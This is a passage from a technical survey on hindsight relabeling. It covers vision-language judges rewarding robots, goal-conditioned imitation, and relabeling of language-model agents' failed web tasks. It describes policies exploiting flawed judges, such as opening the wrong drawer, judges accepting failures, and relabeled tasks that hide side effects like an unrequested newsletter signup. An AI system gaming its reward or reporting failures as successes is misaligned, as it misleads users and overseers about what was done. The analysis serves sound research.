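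Hindsight relabeling can't explain these failures, because each robot was learning a single task and there was no other goal to swap in. A classifier for "mug on coaster" also can't be used to relabel failed attempts, since it only rates how well a state fits that one outcome. Designers who use such a classifier lose HER's main source of learning signal, though the gradual reward makes up for some of it.

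### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, needs no examples of the task. The software gives it a video of the attempt and an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster", then asks whether the robot succeeded. The instruction doesn't mention the lamp or the elbow, so in principle the model can ignore them.

In practice, these models accept many failed attempts as successes. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its model, trained to detect robot failures, recognized 91 per cent of successful attempts but accepted about 24 per cent of failed ones.

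How much this matters depends on how often the robot succeeds. The following table applies Guardian's rates to 100 attempts.

| Robot's true success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 22.8 | 83% |
| 20% | 18.2 | 19.2 | 51% |
| 80% | 72.8 | 4.8 | 6% |

A robot that has just started learning fails most of the time, so most of its rewards would be for failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a case in which 91 per cent of the 699 attempts a judge declared successful were failures.

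Hindsight relabeling credits an attempt only with a goal it reached, whereas a false positive teaches the robot that a failed attempt reached the original goal.

#### How often the judges are wrong

The broadest test is *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which gave 13 models 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but it dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

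The models did well when the outcome could be judged by which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it often included a doubtful detail, yet the final answer was still "success". In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

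Gemini 3 Flash caught 40 per cent of 30 staged kitchen failures in one run and 57 per cent in another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that another judge accepted 61 of 101 failed runs on a simulated benchmark. Some specialized models make the opposite error. One labeled 28 of 30 real successes as failures, which would leave a robot with almost nothing to learn from.

Training a judge for a particular robot can help a great deal. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on 268 new attempts by the type of robot the judge was built for. The judge rated a random success above a random failure 99.3 per cent of the time. This fell to 89.0 per cent with robots and laboratories that were not in its training data.

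Good training data has to include failures, but large collections of robot videos contain few. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created more failures using a method they call "inverse-HER". They keep a successful video but change the instruction to one the robot didn't carry out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at "clean the pot on the stove". They also created failures by ending videos before the robot had finished.

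Their judges rate progress from 1 to 5. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. The larger judge had the lowest error of the 22 models they compared.

#### Training a robot on the judge's verdicts

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person, their larger judge, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. They then measured the true success rate over 20 trials.

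| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues' judge | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A judge can thus be good enough to train a robot without being as good as a person. Robots that started from random movements did worse. In *SOLE-R1*'s experiments, robots rewarded by GPT-5 reached 50 per cent success on only 7 of 40 tasks, and those rewarded by Gemini on 5. In most of the failures, the judge gave high scores but the robot rarely succeeded. Robots rewarded by the paper's own judge, which was trained on clumsy attempts as well as expert ones, reached 50 per cent on 24 tasks. When these robots failed, it was more often because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

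*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in a task where a robot had to fit a nut onto a peg. The reward from a vision-language model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object.

To fix this, Gumbsch and colleagues rewrite the instruction before training. A second model proposes new wordings, and the software keeps those that give fewer errors on a handful of demonstrations, weighting false positives 100 times as heavily as missed successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, on clips of a robot moving a can, this cut the false-positive rate from 26.1 per cent to 0, but the judge then recognized only 68.8 per cent of the real successes. This is probably a good trade for a robot that rarely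 succeeds, because the few rewards it gets are for the right thing. Taken too far, the weighting produces an instruction that makes the model reject everything, so they repeat the search from different starting points.

A judge can also become less reliable as the robot improves. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) concludes that a better policy may make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones are harder for a fixed judge to detect. The judge's accuracy measured before training may therefore overstate its accuracy afterward.

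#### A rising success rate can hide the problem

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a robot can get better at its task and at a wrong task at the same time. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using success probabilities from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own measure of success as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

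The usual check of a judge's accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In most of the failures in the data, the robot had achieved little, so they were easy to recognize.

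Luo and colleagues explain the result by how training changes the odds of each attempt. Their analysis assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty makes an attempt τ more or less likely according to

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace, even if it is a failure.

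Before training, 17.2 per cent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 per cent opened the wrong drawer. If training had doubled the odds of each outcome relative to all other failures, the rates would have risen to about 26 and 21 per cent. The rates measured after training were close to these, at 27.4 and 25.0 per cent.

The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before training to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer. The rate was 10.0 per cent for policies trained on the simulator's measure. This happened without relabeling, since the instruction stayed the same throughout.

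Luo and colleagues fix this by redrawing each video before Robometer scores it, returning every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. A robot that opens only the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's measure. But the redrawn video also hides side effects. If the robot opens both drawers, Robometer scores a scene in which the upper one never moved.

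## Imitating relabeled trajectories, detours included

HER uses failed attempts to estimate values, and the agent then picks the action with the highest value. A simpler method copies the recorded actions without estimating values. Since an attempt's actions led to the spot where it ended, the software can treat them as an expert's demonstration of how to get there, although an expert would often have taken a shorter route.

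### Every attempt becomes a demonstration

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues named this method goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. For every step t of an attempt and every later step t + h, the software stores the action aₜ as the correct one for state sₜ, with goal sₜ₊ₕ and h steps left. A 50-step attempt, the length they used, yields 1,225 examples. A network learns to predict the stored actions, the agent makes new attempts with the updated network, and the cycle repeats.

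If only the final state s_T serves as a goal, training maximizes

J_GCSL(π) = E[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = s_T, h = T − t)],

where E is the average over recorded attempts. The quantity that Ghosh and colleagues actually care about is

J(π) = E_g[P(s_T = g)],

the probability of being at the desired goal when the episode ends. The number of steps the agent needed doesn't appear in it. They point out that this objective gives no incentive to find the shortest path, and they count that partly as a virtue, since a longer route can be safer than a risky shortcut. It also suits relabeling. An attempt that ended at some state is a flawless demonstration of how to be there at the end, but not of how to get there quickly.

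They prove two guarantees. One is a lower bound on success:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

Here α is the largest difference in action probabilities (the total variation distance) between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and C doesn't depend on the new policy. The bound is useful only if the two policies are very close. With 50 steps, the penalty is 9,800α². Once α passes about 0.01, the penalty exceeds 1, the highest possible success probability.

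The other guarantee requires a deterministic environment and a data-collecting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the learned policy is within ε of the best GCSL policy for every state, goal and remaining time, its success probability falls short of the optimum by less than εT, where T is the number of steps. With 50 steps and an ε of 0.001, the shortfall is under 5 percentage points.

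Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving through rooms, pushing a block, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and turning a valve with a robotic claw. They compared it with TD3-HER, a value-based learner with relabeling, and with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from fresh attempts without relabeling. GCSL did at least as well as the better of the two on every task except the door, where PPO was slightly ahead. Its lead was large on the pushing and claw tasks. The score was the distance from the goal at the last step, so taking a detour did not worsen it.

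### Eighty detours and twenty direct moves

Suppose a robot at S can reach G directly in one step or through A and B in three. Each move has a fixed outcome, and the robot can stay at G. The software has 100 recorded attempts that ended at G, of which 80 took the detour and 20 went directly. It relabels each attempt with its final state as the goal.

A robot that imitates these attempts takes the detour 80 per cent of the time and needs 2.6 steps on average instead of 1. It still reaches G every time, so the detours only slow it down. A robot that always takes the most probable action, as GCSL's agent did when collecting data after an initial random phase, would take the detour every time.

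Trained on the same relabeled recordings, a value-based learner with a reward of −1 per step assigns −1 to the direct route and −3 to the detour. It takes the direct route, and would do so even if only one of the 100 attempts had taken it. The relabeled data still contain the wasted steps, but plain imitation doesn't penalize them. The result depends on the reward as much as on the learner. If the only reward were for being at G at the end, with no discounting, the two routes would tie for a value-based learner too.

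Repeating the imitation doesn't help, because four fifths of the new attempts are detours again. Russo explains why in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. For a single goal, he proves that exact imitation of successful attempts never lowers the success rate, and that the improvement depends on a quantity he calls action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their average)²,

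where both are weighted by how often the old policy took each action. The direct move and the detour both succeed every time, so I(S) is zero and the policy stays as it was.

GCSL uses every later state as a goal, which changes this slightly. In a 50-step attempt, a robot that goes directly spends 50 steps at G and so supplies 50 examples of its first move toward G, while one that takes a detour supplies 48. The odds of a detour fall from 4:1 to 3.84:1. If the robot pursued only G and trained on fresh attempts each round, it would need 34 rounds to reach even odds.

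Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. So if nobody recorded a direct move, the robot would never learn one by imitation. Their bounds for one-step problems also allow for slow progress when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best.

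### When a detour becomes a failure

If the robot now has to reach G within two steps, the policy learned from the 100 attempts succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, because the detour takes three.

The problem disappears if the recordings had the same deadline. An attempt that took the detour is then cut off at B after two steps, and the software relabels it with B as its goal. Only the direct attempts have G as their goal, so the robot copies them every time. Russo's formula gives the size of the improvement. The actions' success rates are now 0 and 1, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the influence is 4. The robot's success rate therefore rises by 400 per cent, from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

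Another remedy is to give the policy the remaining time as input. If the software uses every later state as a goal, the examples at S are as follows.

| Steps left | Examples of a first move toward G | Share of detours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 20 direct | 0% |
| 3 or more | 80 detours, 20 direct | 80% |

The robot now meets the two-step deadline, but with ten steps left it takes the detour as often as before. A user could get the direct route by always asking the robot to arrive in one step, but would have to know that one step is enough.

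Ghosh and colleagues left the remaining time out of their main implementation, although their guarantee for deterministic worlds assumes it. When they added it, the agent learned faster on the landing task but did worse on pushing. They acknowledge that GCSL could in theory learn roundabout routes, but found its routes fairly direct. They attribute this to one network having to serve every remaining time, which encourages consistent behavior.

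Mixed routes can also cause failure when there is no deadline. Many robot policies output a single continuous action, and training minimizes its squared distance from the recorded ones. If 80 attempts pass a pillar by steering 30 degrees left and 20 by steering 30 degrees right, the prediction with the lowest error is the average, 18 degrees left, which may lead into the pillar. GCSL avoided this by dividing the action range into a grid and learning a probability for each cell.

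### Attempts that had another purpose

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this kind of imitation can leave an agent worse than it was before training. They judge policies by discounted reward, so late arrival counts against an agent. They split each round into two steps:

averaging: β(a | s) = Σ_g β(a | s, g) · p(g | s)

improvement: π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) · β(a | s)

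The averaging step merges the agent's policies for all its goals into one, weighting each goal in state s by how often the agent was pursuing it there. The improvement step then favors the actions that tended to lead to g, as measured by Q, the value under the merged policy. The improvement step never makes the merged policy worse, but the merged policy may be much worse than the agent's previous policy for g.

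An extension of the robot example shows this. Before training, the robot always goes directly to G when asked to reach G. Users want it at B nine times as often, so it makes 90 attempts at B and 10 at G. Of the attempts at B, 50 stop there and 40 overshoot and end at G. After relabeling with final states, 50 attempts have G as their goal, and 40 of these are detours. One round of imitation therefore increases the average number of steps the robot needs to reach G from 1 to 2.6.

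Relabeling does cause some of the loss here. If the robot had copied only its original attempts at G, it would have kept taking the direct route. But a value-based learner could have used the same 40 overshoots without harm, so the damage comes from relabeling trajectories and then imitating them without evaluating them.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method can miss the best policy, produce a policy worse than the one it started from, and get worse with every round. More data or a larger network wouldn't prevent this. In their counterexample, an agent makes a single decision for one of two equally likely tasks, and one round of imitation lowers its return by about 13 per cent. They also tested a small navigation problem in which one goal came up nine times as often as the other. Imitation learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

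This doesn't contradict the guarantee for deterministic worlds, which covers only whether the agent ends at its goal. The robot that learned the detour still reaches its goal every time. Whether it has become worse depends on whether arriving late counts as failure.

#### Undoing the averaging

Their correction trains a second network, π_N(a | s), to predict the recorded actions without seeing any goal. The agent then chooses actions according to

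π_new(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s),

where β is the old policy for that goal. In the example, the direct move makes up 20 per cent of the first moves in attempts relabeled with G but only 10 per cent of all first moves, a ratio of 2. For the detour, the ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The old policy for G never took the detour, so the product is zero and the robot keeps going directly.

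The ratio is still a distorted measure of quality. The detour looks less than half as good as the direct move because 50 of the robots that started it stopped at B, where they were meant to go. To prove that the method converges, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter that discards an attempt unless the policy for the substitute goal would have produced it with nearly the same probability. A strict filter would discard all 40 overshoots, and with them much of the data that relabeling is supposed to provide. Eysenbach and colleagues did not use the filter in their main experiments.

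On the tasks from the GCSL paper, the correction produced a median gain of only 3 per cent. The median gain was 149 per cent when the recorded agent had avoided its best action 95 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent when the goals came from a narrower range. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the original tasks happened to be easy because their data were close to uniform. That seems right, and would also help explain why GCSL's routes looked fairly direct.

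They also question whether every attempt should count as a success at something. On a one-dimensional grid, they trained agents to move far to the left or right. One version counted every state except the start as a success for one of the two directions, while the other counted only the outermost states. The stricter rule gave better policies when data were plentiful but worse ones when data were scarce, because it discards most attempts. A designer with enough recordings can therefore use a stricter definition of success.

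If only one goal matters, a simpler solution is to pursue only that goal when collecting new attempts. This removes the averaging step, and with exact updates the agent reaches the optimum. Imitation has a separate problem in random environments, where it can copy actions that succeeded by luck.

### Why people imitate anyway

Imitation is much easier to get working. GCSL trains one network to predict recorded actions, while TD3-HER maintains four: a policy, a value estimate and a slowly updated copy of each. Ghosh and colleagues found that GCSL's results varied less than TD3-HER's across nine combinations of network size and update frequency. GCSL also made better use of 200 expert demonstrations of pushing. TD3-HER improved little on the policy it first copied from them.

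The training loss also helps predict the success rate. Russo proves that in a deterministic world, if the loss is Δ above its minimum, the success rate is within √(Δ/2) of what exact imitation of successes would achieve. A value-based learner can overestimate untried actions and has no such simple check on those errors, while imitation stays close to the recorded behavior.

#### Copying the better attempts more often

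Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, still imitate relabeled trajectories but give some examples more weight. They start with a task where a point must reach a goal as quickly as possible. GCSL learned from random movements and took detours, while their method, WGCSL (a baseline in the safety experiments described earlier), learned direct routes.

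It multiplies three weights:

- A discount, γ to the power of the number of steps between the action and the relabeled goal, favors shorter routes.
- An exponential of the action's advantage favors actions that a learned value function rates above the policy's usual choice.
- A cutoff keeps full weight for examples whose advantage is above a threshold and reduces the rest to 0.05. The threshold rises during training until only the top fifth keep full weight.

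The weights have very different effects when applied to the 80 detours and 20 direct moves. Here γ = 0.98, each step at G gives a reward of 1, and values are computed for the recorded mixture of routes.

| Weights | Share of detours the robot copies |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Discount | 79% |
| Discount and advantage | 35% |
| All three | 3% |

The discount is the only weight that needs no value function, and it barely helps when a detour wastes just two steps. With the discount alone, γ would have to be below 0.5 for the robot to choose the direct route. This fits Yang and colleagues' tests, in which all three weights improved on GCSL but the two that use values helped more. The more effective weights therefore require a value estimate, which GCSL does not.

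The main comparison used only recorded data. The score is one point for each step at the goal, so it rewards arriving early as well as succeeding.

| Task and source of recordings | GCSL | WGCSL | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point, random actions | 30.8 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Moving a point, expert | 39.3 | 44.4 | 24.7 |
| Fetch pushing, random actions | 5.0 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Fetch pushing, expert | 28.6 | 39.1 | 31.5 |
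| Hand reaching, expert | 0.6 | 26.7 | 0.05 |

HER was the best of the three at moving a point when it learned from random actions but the worst when it learned from expert ones, perhaps because random movements cover more of the space. On the hand task, its value estimates became far too high. These are arguments for imitation, although plain GCSL did not work on the hand task either.

### Scores on OGBench

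OGBench, a benchmark for learning from recorded data, includes a plain imitation method called goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC), which is GCSL without collecting new attempts. Park and colleagues define the aim as reaching any goal in the fewest steps, but they score agents by whether the goal is reached. An agent that wanders but arrives before time runs out scores the same as one that goes directly, so the table understates how much detours slow agents down.

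It gives percentage success rates for one dataset from each family. GCIVL and GCIQL estimate values from recorded data. QRL learns a kind of distance between states, CRL is a contrastive method, and HIQL uses values to choose subgoals.

| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a large maze | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
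| Humanoid in a medium maze | 8 | 24 | 27 | 21 | 60 | 89 |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | 5 | 47 | 50 | 8 | 23 | 58 |
| Moving one cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Drawer, window, cube and locks | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Nine-button puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

GCIVL did best in the remaining family, drawing with simulated materials. Imitation was far behind the best method everywhere, and the gap was widest on the button puzzle. But estimating values doesn't always beat imitation, since QRL did no better on the three tasks with a robot arm.

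Detours probably explain part of the gap. For the maze recordings, a scripted agent traveled to one random goal after another, so a long relabeled stretch may pass through several places unrelated to its new goal. In the arm recordings, a script picked up blocks or pressed buttons in random order, so much of what happened before a given arrangement was irrelevant to it.

Imitation also has trouble joining attempts. If one recording runs from S to M and another from M to G, no single attempt demonstrates the trip from S to G. A value-based learner can carry the value of M back to S if the software also relabels the first recording with G. Vélez García and colleagues note that imitation has no explicit way to extend reachability information beyond the demonstrated transitions.

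Yet imitation did surprisingly well on some datasets that Park and colleagues built to test this. It had the highest average on one version of the ball task, 24 per cent against 21 for GCIVL and 15 for HIQL. With camera images in a medium maze, it scored 67 per cent, while GCIVL, GCIQL and QRL each scored 6 or below. Networks evidently generalize to some combinations absent from their training data, though Park and colleagues leave the reason open.

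A newer comparison suggests that the form of the policy matters too. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), plain imitation (BC) scored 25 per cent on the large point maze, close to the earlier result. FBC, which is probably imitation with a policy that can represent several distinct routes, scored 71 per cent and beat all twelve other methods, including the value-based ones. This would make sense if plain imitation had been averaging incompatible routes. However, QRL scored only 7 per cent there, compared with 86 in Park and colleagues' results for what appears to be the same task, so details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice of method. FBC also didn't lead on every task. On one goal in another environment, it scored 13 per cent, against 87 for CRL.

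## Language-model agents that write the task after the attempt

Many software agents now run on language models and browse websites or call other programs in response to written requests. Their goals are sentences, so relabeling a failed attempt means writing a new request. A language model reads the record of what the agent did and writes an instruction that those actions fulfill. The software then stores the instruction with the record, either as training data or as a note that the agent reads before later tasks.

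In the block-pushing tasks, the designer chose the goal map before training, and the map used the same features of every state. A sentence can describe any part of a record and omit the rest. Because the labeling model writes the sentence after the attempt, its output determines which features count as well as the goal. Relabeling with sentences can therefore change the success test, which stays fixed in HER.

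### A flight to Rome

In a made-up example, a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Rome. The agent buys the cheapest fare, which is non-refundable, and signs the user up for the airline's newsletter. The attempt failed, so a labeling model gives the record a new task, "Book a flight to Rome".

The new label is true, but it leaves out both the condition the agent missed and the newsletter. The quality of such a label depends on whether it is true of the record, whether a user would plausibly ask for the task it describes, and whether that user would accept how the agent did it.

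| Label | True of the record? | Would a user ask for it? | Would that user accept how the agent did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a refundable flight to Rome | No | Yes | No |
| Book a flight to Rome | Yes | Yes | No, because of the newsletter |
| Book a non-refundable flight to Rome and sign me up for the newsletter | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Find flights to Rome (record cut off after the search) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

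The third label makes the newsletter part of the goal, so the record counts as a complete success at a task almost nobody wants, as with the earlier "box on lower 3, vase broken". The last label passes every test, but the agent learns nothing about booking from it.

The missing condition does little harm in a single record, since someone who asks only for a flight to Rome may well want the cheapest fare, but it matters more over many records. Suppose 100 users ask for a refundable flight and the agent books one for 20 of them. After relabeling, all 100 records count as successes, but only 20 labels mention refunds. In the other 80, the agent picks the cheapest fare. Because the labeler drops the condition whenever the agent fails to meet it, the conditions that agents most often fail to meet become the rarest in the new data. HER would also keep the 80 failures under their original goal,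 with their penalties, but an agent that only imitates successes never trains on those versions.

### Labels from a script, then from a model

An early version for language models used a script to relabel instructions, with no free-form writing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, had a model answer reasoning questions, such as logic puzzles and counting problems. The script checked each answer and replaced the instruction with one that matched the result, so a wrong answer became, in effect, a good response to a request for a wrong answer.

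These labels are true as long as the script grades the answers correctly. Hardly anyone would ask for a wrong answer, but contrasting such requests with requests for correct answers lets the model learn from its mistakes. At test time, users ask only for correct answers. Across 12 tasks, the method beat PPO by 11.2 per cent and a method that imitated only the correct answers by 32.6 per cent.

Web tasks have too many possible outcomes for a script to name. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the labels. The agent first acts on a web page without an instruction. The labeler writes an instruction that fits the recorded actions, the agent tries to carry it out, and the labeler describes the new attempt. This repeats for up to five rounds, until a filter accepts a pair of instruction and attempt. The agent later uses pairs that resemble its current task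 as examples. On ten small web tasks, this raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0, or to 53.0 without the repeated rounds.

Murty and colleagues told the labeler to write instructions to which every step contributes, so a label that followed this rule would have to mention the newsletter. But their filter for web tasks, another prompted model, is given only the instruction, the first page and the last page, so it would miss the newsletter unless the last page showed it. The filter also let through clearly false labels. When the researchers removed by hand the examples that didn't achieve their instructions, the score rose by another 7 points. The true labels covered only some of what users want. For example, all of BAGEL's flight-booking examples were for December, while the test requests were spread more evenly over the year.

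*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up method, scaled this up to real websites. The exploring agent imitates a type of user described to it, which makes its behavior more varied and its tasks more plausible. Every four steps, a labeler writes a task for the record so far, and a second prompted model scores the match between them from 1 to 5. If the score is too low, the software abandons the attempt. Training on over 10,000 examples collected this way raised a small model's success rate from 1.0 to 16.3 per cent on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted copies of shops, forums and other sites. On live websites, the best version's success rate rose from 4.4 to 35.2 per cent.

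NNetNav also changes the actions. The exploring agent had no fixed task, so some of its steps may not suit the instruction assigned afterward. For each page in the record, the software therefore prompts a model to choose an action given the new instruction, and uses that action as the training target. On the page with the newsletter box, the model would probably go straight to payment. But the next page in the record still comes from the original click, and nobody has checked where the new action would have led.

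On live sites, Murty and colleagues told the agent not to create accounts, log in, or submit content. This prevents many side effects during exploration, but it also keeps out of the data any tasks that need those steps, such as most bookings.

*OS-Genesis* similarly explores computer and phone apps at random and then writes the task. *HATS* (2026) adds a check that the instruction and the record match.

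### ECHO rewrites the attempt too

Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, go further with a method called ECHO. The agent's network stays fixed, and the agent improves by reading notes from a memory. After each attempt, the same language model makes three kinds of call:

1. It summarises the record, including every object the agent came across.
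2. It lists goals that an agent could pursue in that place.
3. For each goal, it writes a workflow, a short plan in words that starts from the agent's usual starting point.

If the memory already holds a workflow for that goal, the software keeps the shorter of the two.

In one attempt, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The agent had never picked up the star, but ECHO stored a plan for doing so: go north from the start, move toward the star in the northeast, and pick it up. HER would have needed a record of the agent picking it up, while ECHO needs only enough information for the model to guess how an agent could do it.

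For the failed booking, ECHO could in principle write a plan that selects a refundable fare and skips the newsletter. That would be much more useful than relabeling the unchanged record. But the agent never selected a refundable fare, and the plan might rely on a button that the website doesn't have. Rewriting can remove the faults from a record, but the rewritten record is no longer evidence that the steps work.

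#### Where it helped

Hu and colleagues tested ECHO with GPT-4o in two settings. The first, XMiniGrid, is a grid of four rooms with four objects. The agent sees only part of the grid at a time, through text descriptions. In each of ten such worlds, the agent received 16 requests to pick up a random object, with up to 64 steps for each. Everything returned to its starting position between requests, so what the agent learned about the layout stayed useful.

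They compared ECHO with three other agents. ReAct reasons before each action but keeps no notes. Reflexion writes itself advice after each attempt. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores a workflow only if the model judges that the attempt succeeded. ECHO's average reward was 80 per cent higher than ReAct's and 42 per cent higher than the next best method's. After the failure with the key, AWM stored nothing, and Reflexion's advice, such as to be more efficient and avoid unnecessary turns, was too general to help.

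Most of ECHO's lead seems to come from the plans for new goals. AWM improved only slightly when the researchers gave it the rule of keeping the shorter workflow.

The second setting, PeopleJoinQA, has 248 questions across five simulated organizations, in which the agent has to question colleagues to find an answer. Here ECHO keeps the user's question and rewrites only the workflow and the final answer, so it no longer relabels the goal. Reflexion was the most accurate method, with ECHO 4.6 per cent behind. Questions took about eight messages on average, and ECHO and AWM each saved about 1.6 messages per question. No method was best in every organization.

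#### What supports the rewritten steps

ECHO doesn't test a workflow before storing it. To see how many were sound, Hu and colleagues later gave the agent 40 of the grid workflows, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. In four of the six failures the agent strayed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step. The success rate is good for untested plans, though with 40 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 93 per cent. The agent might also have reached some of those goals without a plan.

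The grid makes the other two tests easy. The researchers told the model that every goal is to pick up an object, and every later request is also to pick one up, so any object in the room gives a plausible label. The agent also has little to damage. In PeopleJoinQA, the model may decline to write a workflow if the right answer is unclear, but otherwise nothing confirms the answer it stores, and an error could mislead the agent on later questions.

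Keeping the shorter workflow could cause trouble on a real website because the rule compares the lengths of the descriptions, not the routes. "Choose a fare and pay" is shorter than "Choose a fare, untick the newsletter box and pay", so the memory would keep the version that omits the newsletter box. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short early entry could block better ones. They found this very rare but suggest that future work improve the rule.

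### Changing only the request

Later methods mostly leave the record unchanged. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed attempts from WebArena and from ToolBench, a set of tasks that require calls to online services. One model call discards attempts with major errors, such as invented observations or catastrophic misuse of a tool. A second lists what the agent achieved. A third writes a request that is supposed to sound natural, match the original in complexity and contain only claims that the record supports. A model from a different developer then has to confirm that the record fulfils the request.

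The relabeling process accepted 71.5 per cent of 3,000 failures on WebArena. A small model with no extra training succeeded on 8.2 per cent of 200 new tasks. Training on 500 successful attempts raised this to 17.8 per cent, and adding the relabeled failures raised it to 26.5 per cent. Training on the same failures with their original requests gave only 13.9 per cent, so the new labels mattered.

Three annotators checked a sample of the accepted labels and found 97.1 per cent valid on WebArena and 96.0 per cent on ToolBench. Ding asked them whether the record was a correct and complete demonstration of the new request but didn't show them the original request, so they would have had no way of noticing that a label had dropped "refundable".

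In one example, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open after 9 pm on Sundays. The new request was for the city's best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The explanation for accepting it is that the star and the late opening are absent from the new request and "therefore satisfied vacuously". The explanation also cites a rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't by itself show that the restaurant was the best-rated.

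In the other example, the label may not even be true. A user asked for open issues in a software project that had gone 30 days without an update. According to the printed summary, the agent found 11 open issues, narrowed them to the 8 updated in the past 30 days, and answered that there were 8 open issues and no old ones. The new request was for all open issues. Both models accepted it because the agent had found 11. But if the summary is accurate, the agent's final answer was wrong for both requests. It should have listed the 3 old issues for the first and all 11 open issues for the second.

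AgentHER preserves some of what the labels leave out. A second stage of training presents the same record as a good response to the new request and a bad response to the original. In the flight example, the agent would learn that the booking suits "a flight to Rome" better than "a refundable flight to Rome". The failed originals in HER's buffer play much the same role. Without the second stage, the success rate fell from 26.5 to 24.0 per cent.

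*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) instead restricts what the new label can be. It looks for an opening stretch of a failed attempt that completed a subtask, a prerequisite or a strictly narrower version of the original task. A strict reading of this rule excludes "Book a flight to Rome" because it is broader than the original request. "Find flights to Rome" would pass, and cutting the record there would also remove the wrong fare and the newsletter.

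A subtask can still omit much of what the user wanted. In an example from *SE-GA* (2026), a user asked an agent to look up the next baseball game on BBC Sports and create a reminder for it. The relabeled task keeps the search and drops the reminder. It also specifies finding the game "in the search bar", which reads more like a description of what the agent did than something a user would request.

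### What the filters check

| Method | True of the record | Something a user would ask | Acceptable way of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A script checks the answer | Not checked | Not checked |
| BAGEL (web tasks) | A model compares the task with the first and last pages | Not checked separately | Only if the damage shows on the last page |
| NNetNav | A model compares the task with a description of each change | User descriptions guide exploration | Errors lower the score, with no question about side effects |
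| ECHO (grid) | Not checked before storage | Every goal has the same form as the requests | Not checked |
| AgentHER | Two models must agree | Only the labeler's instructions cover it | The software discards major errors only |

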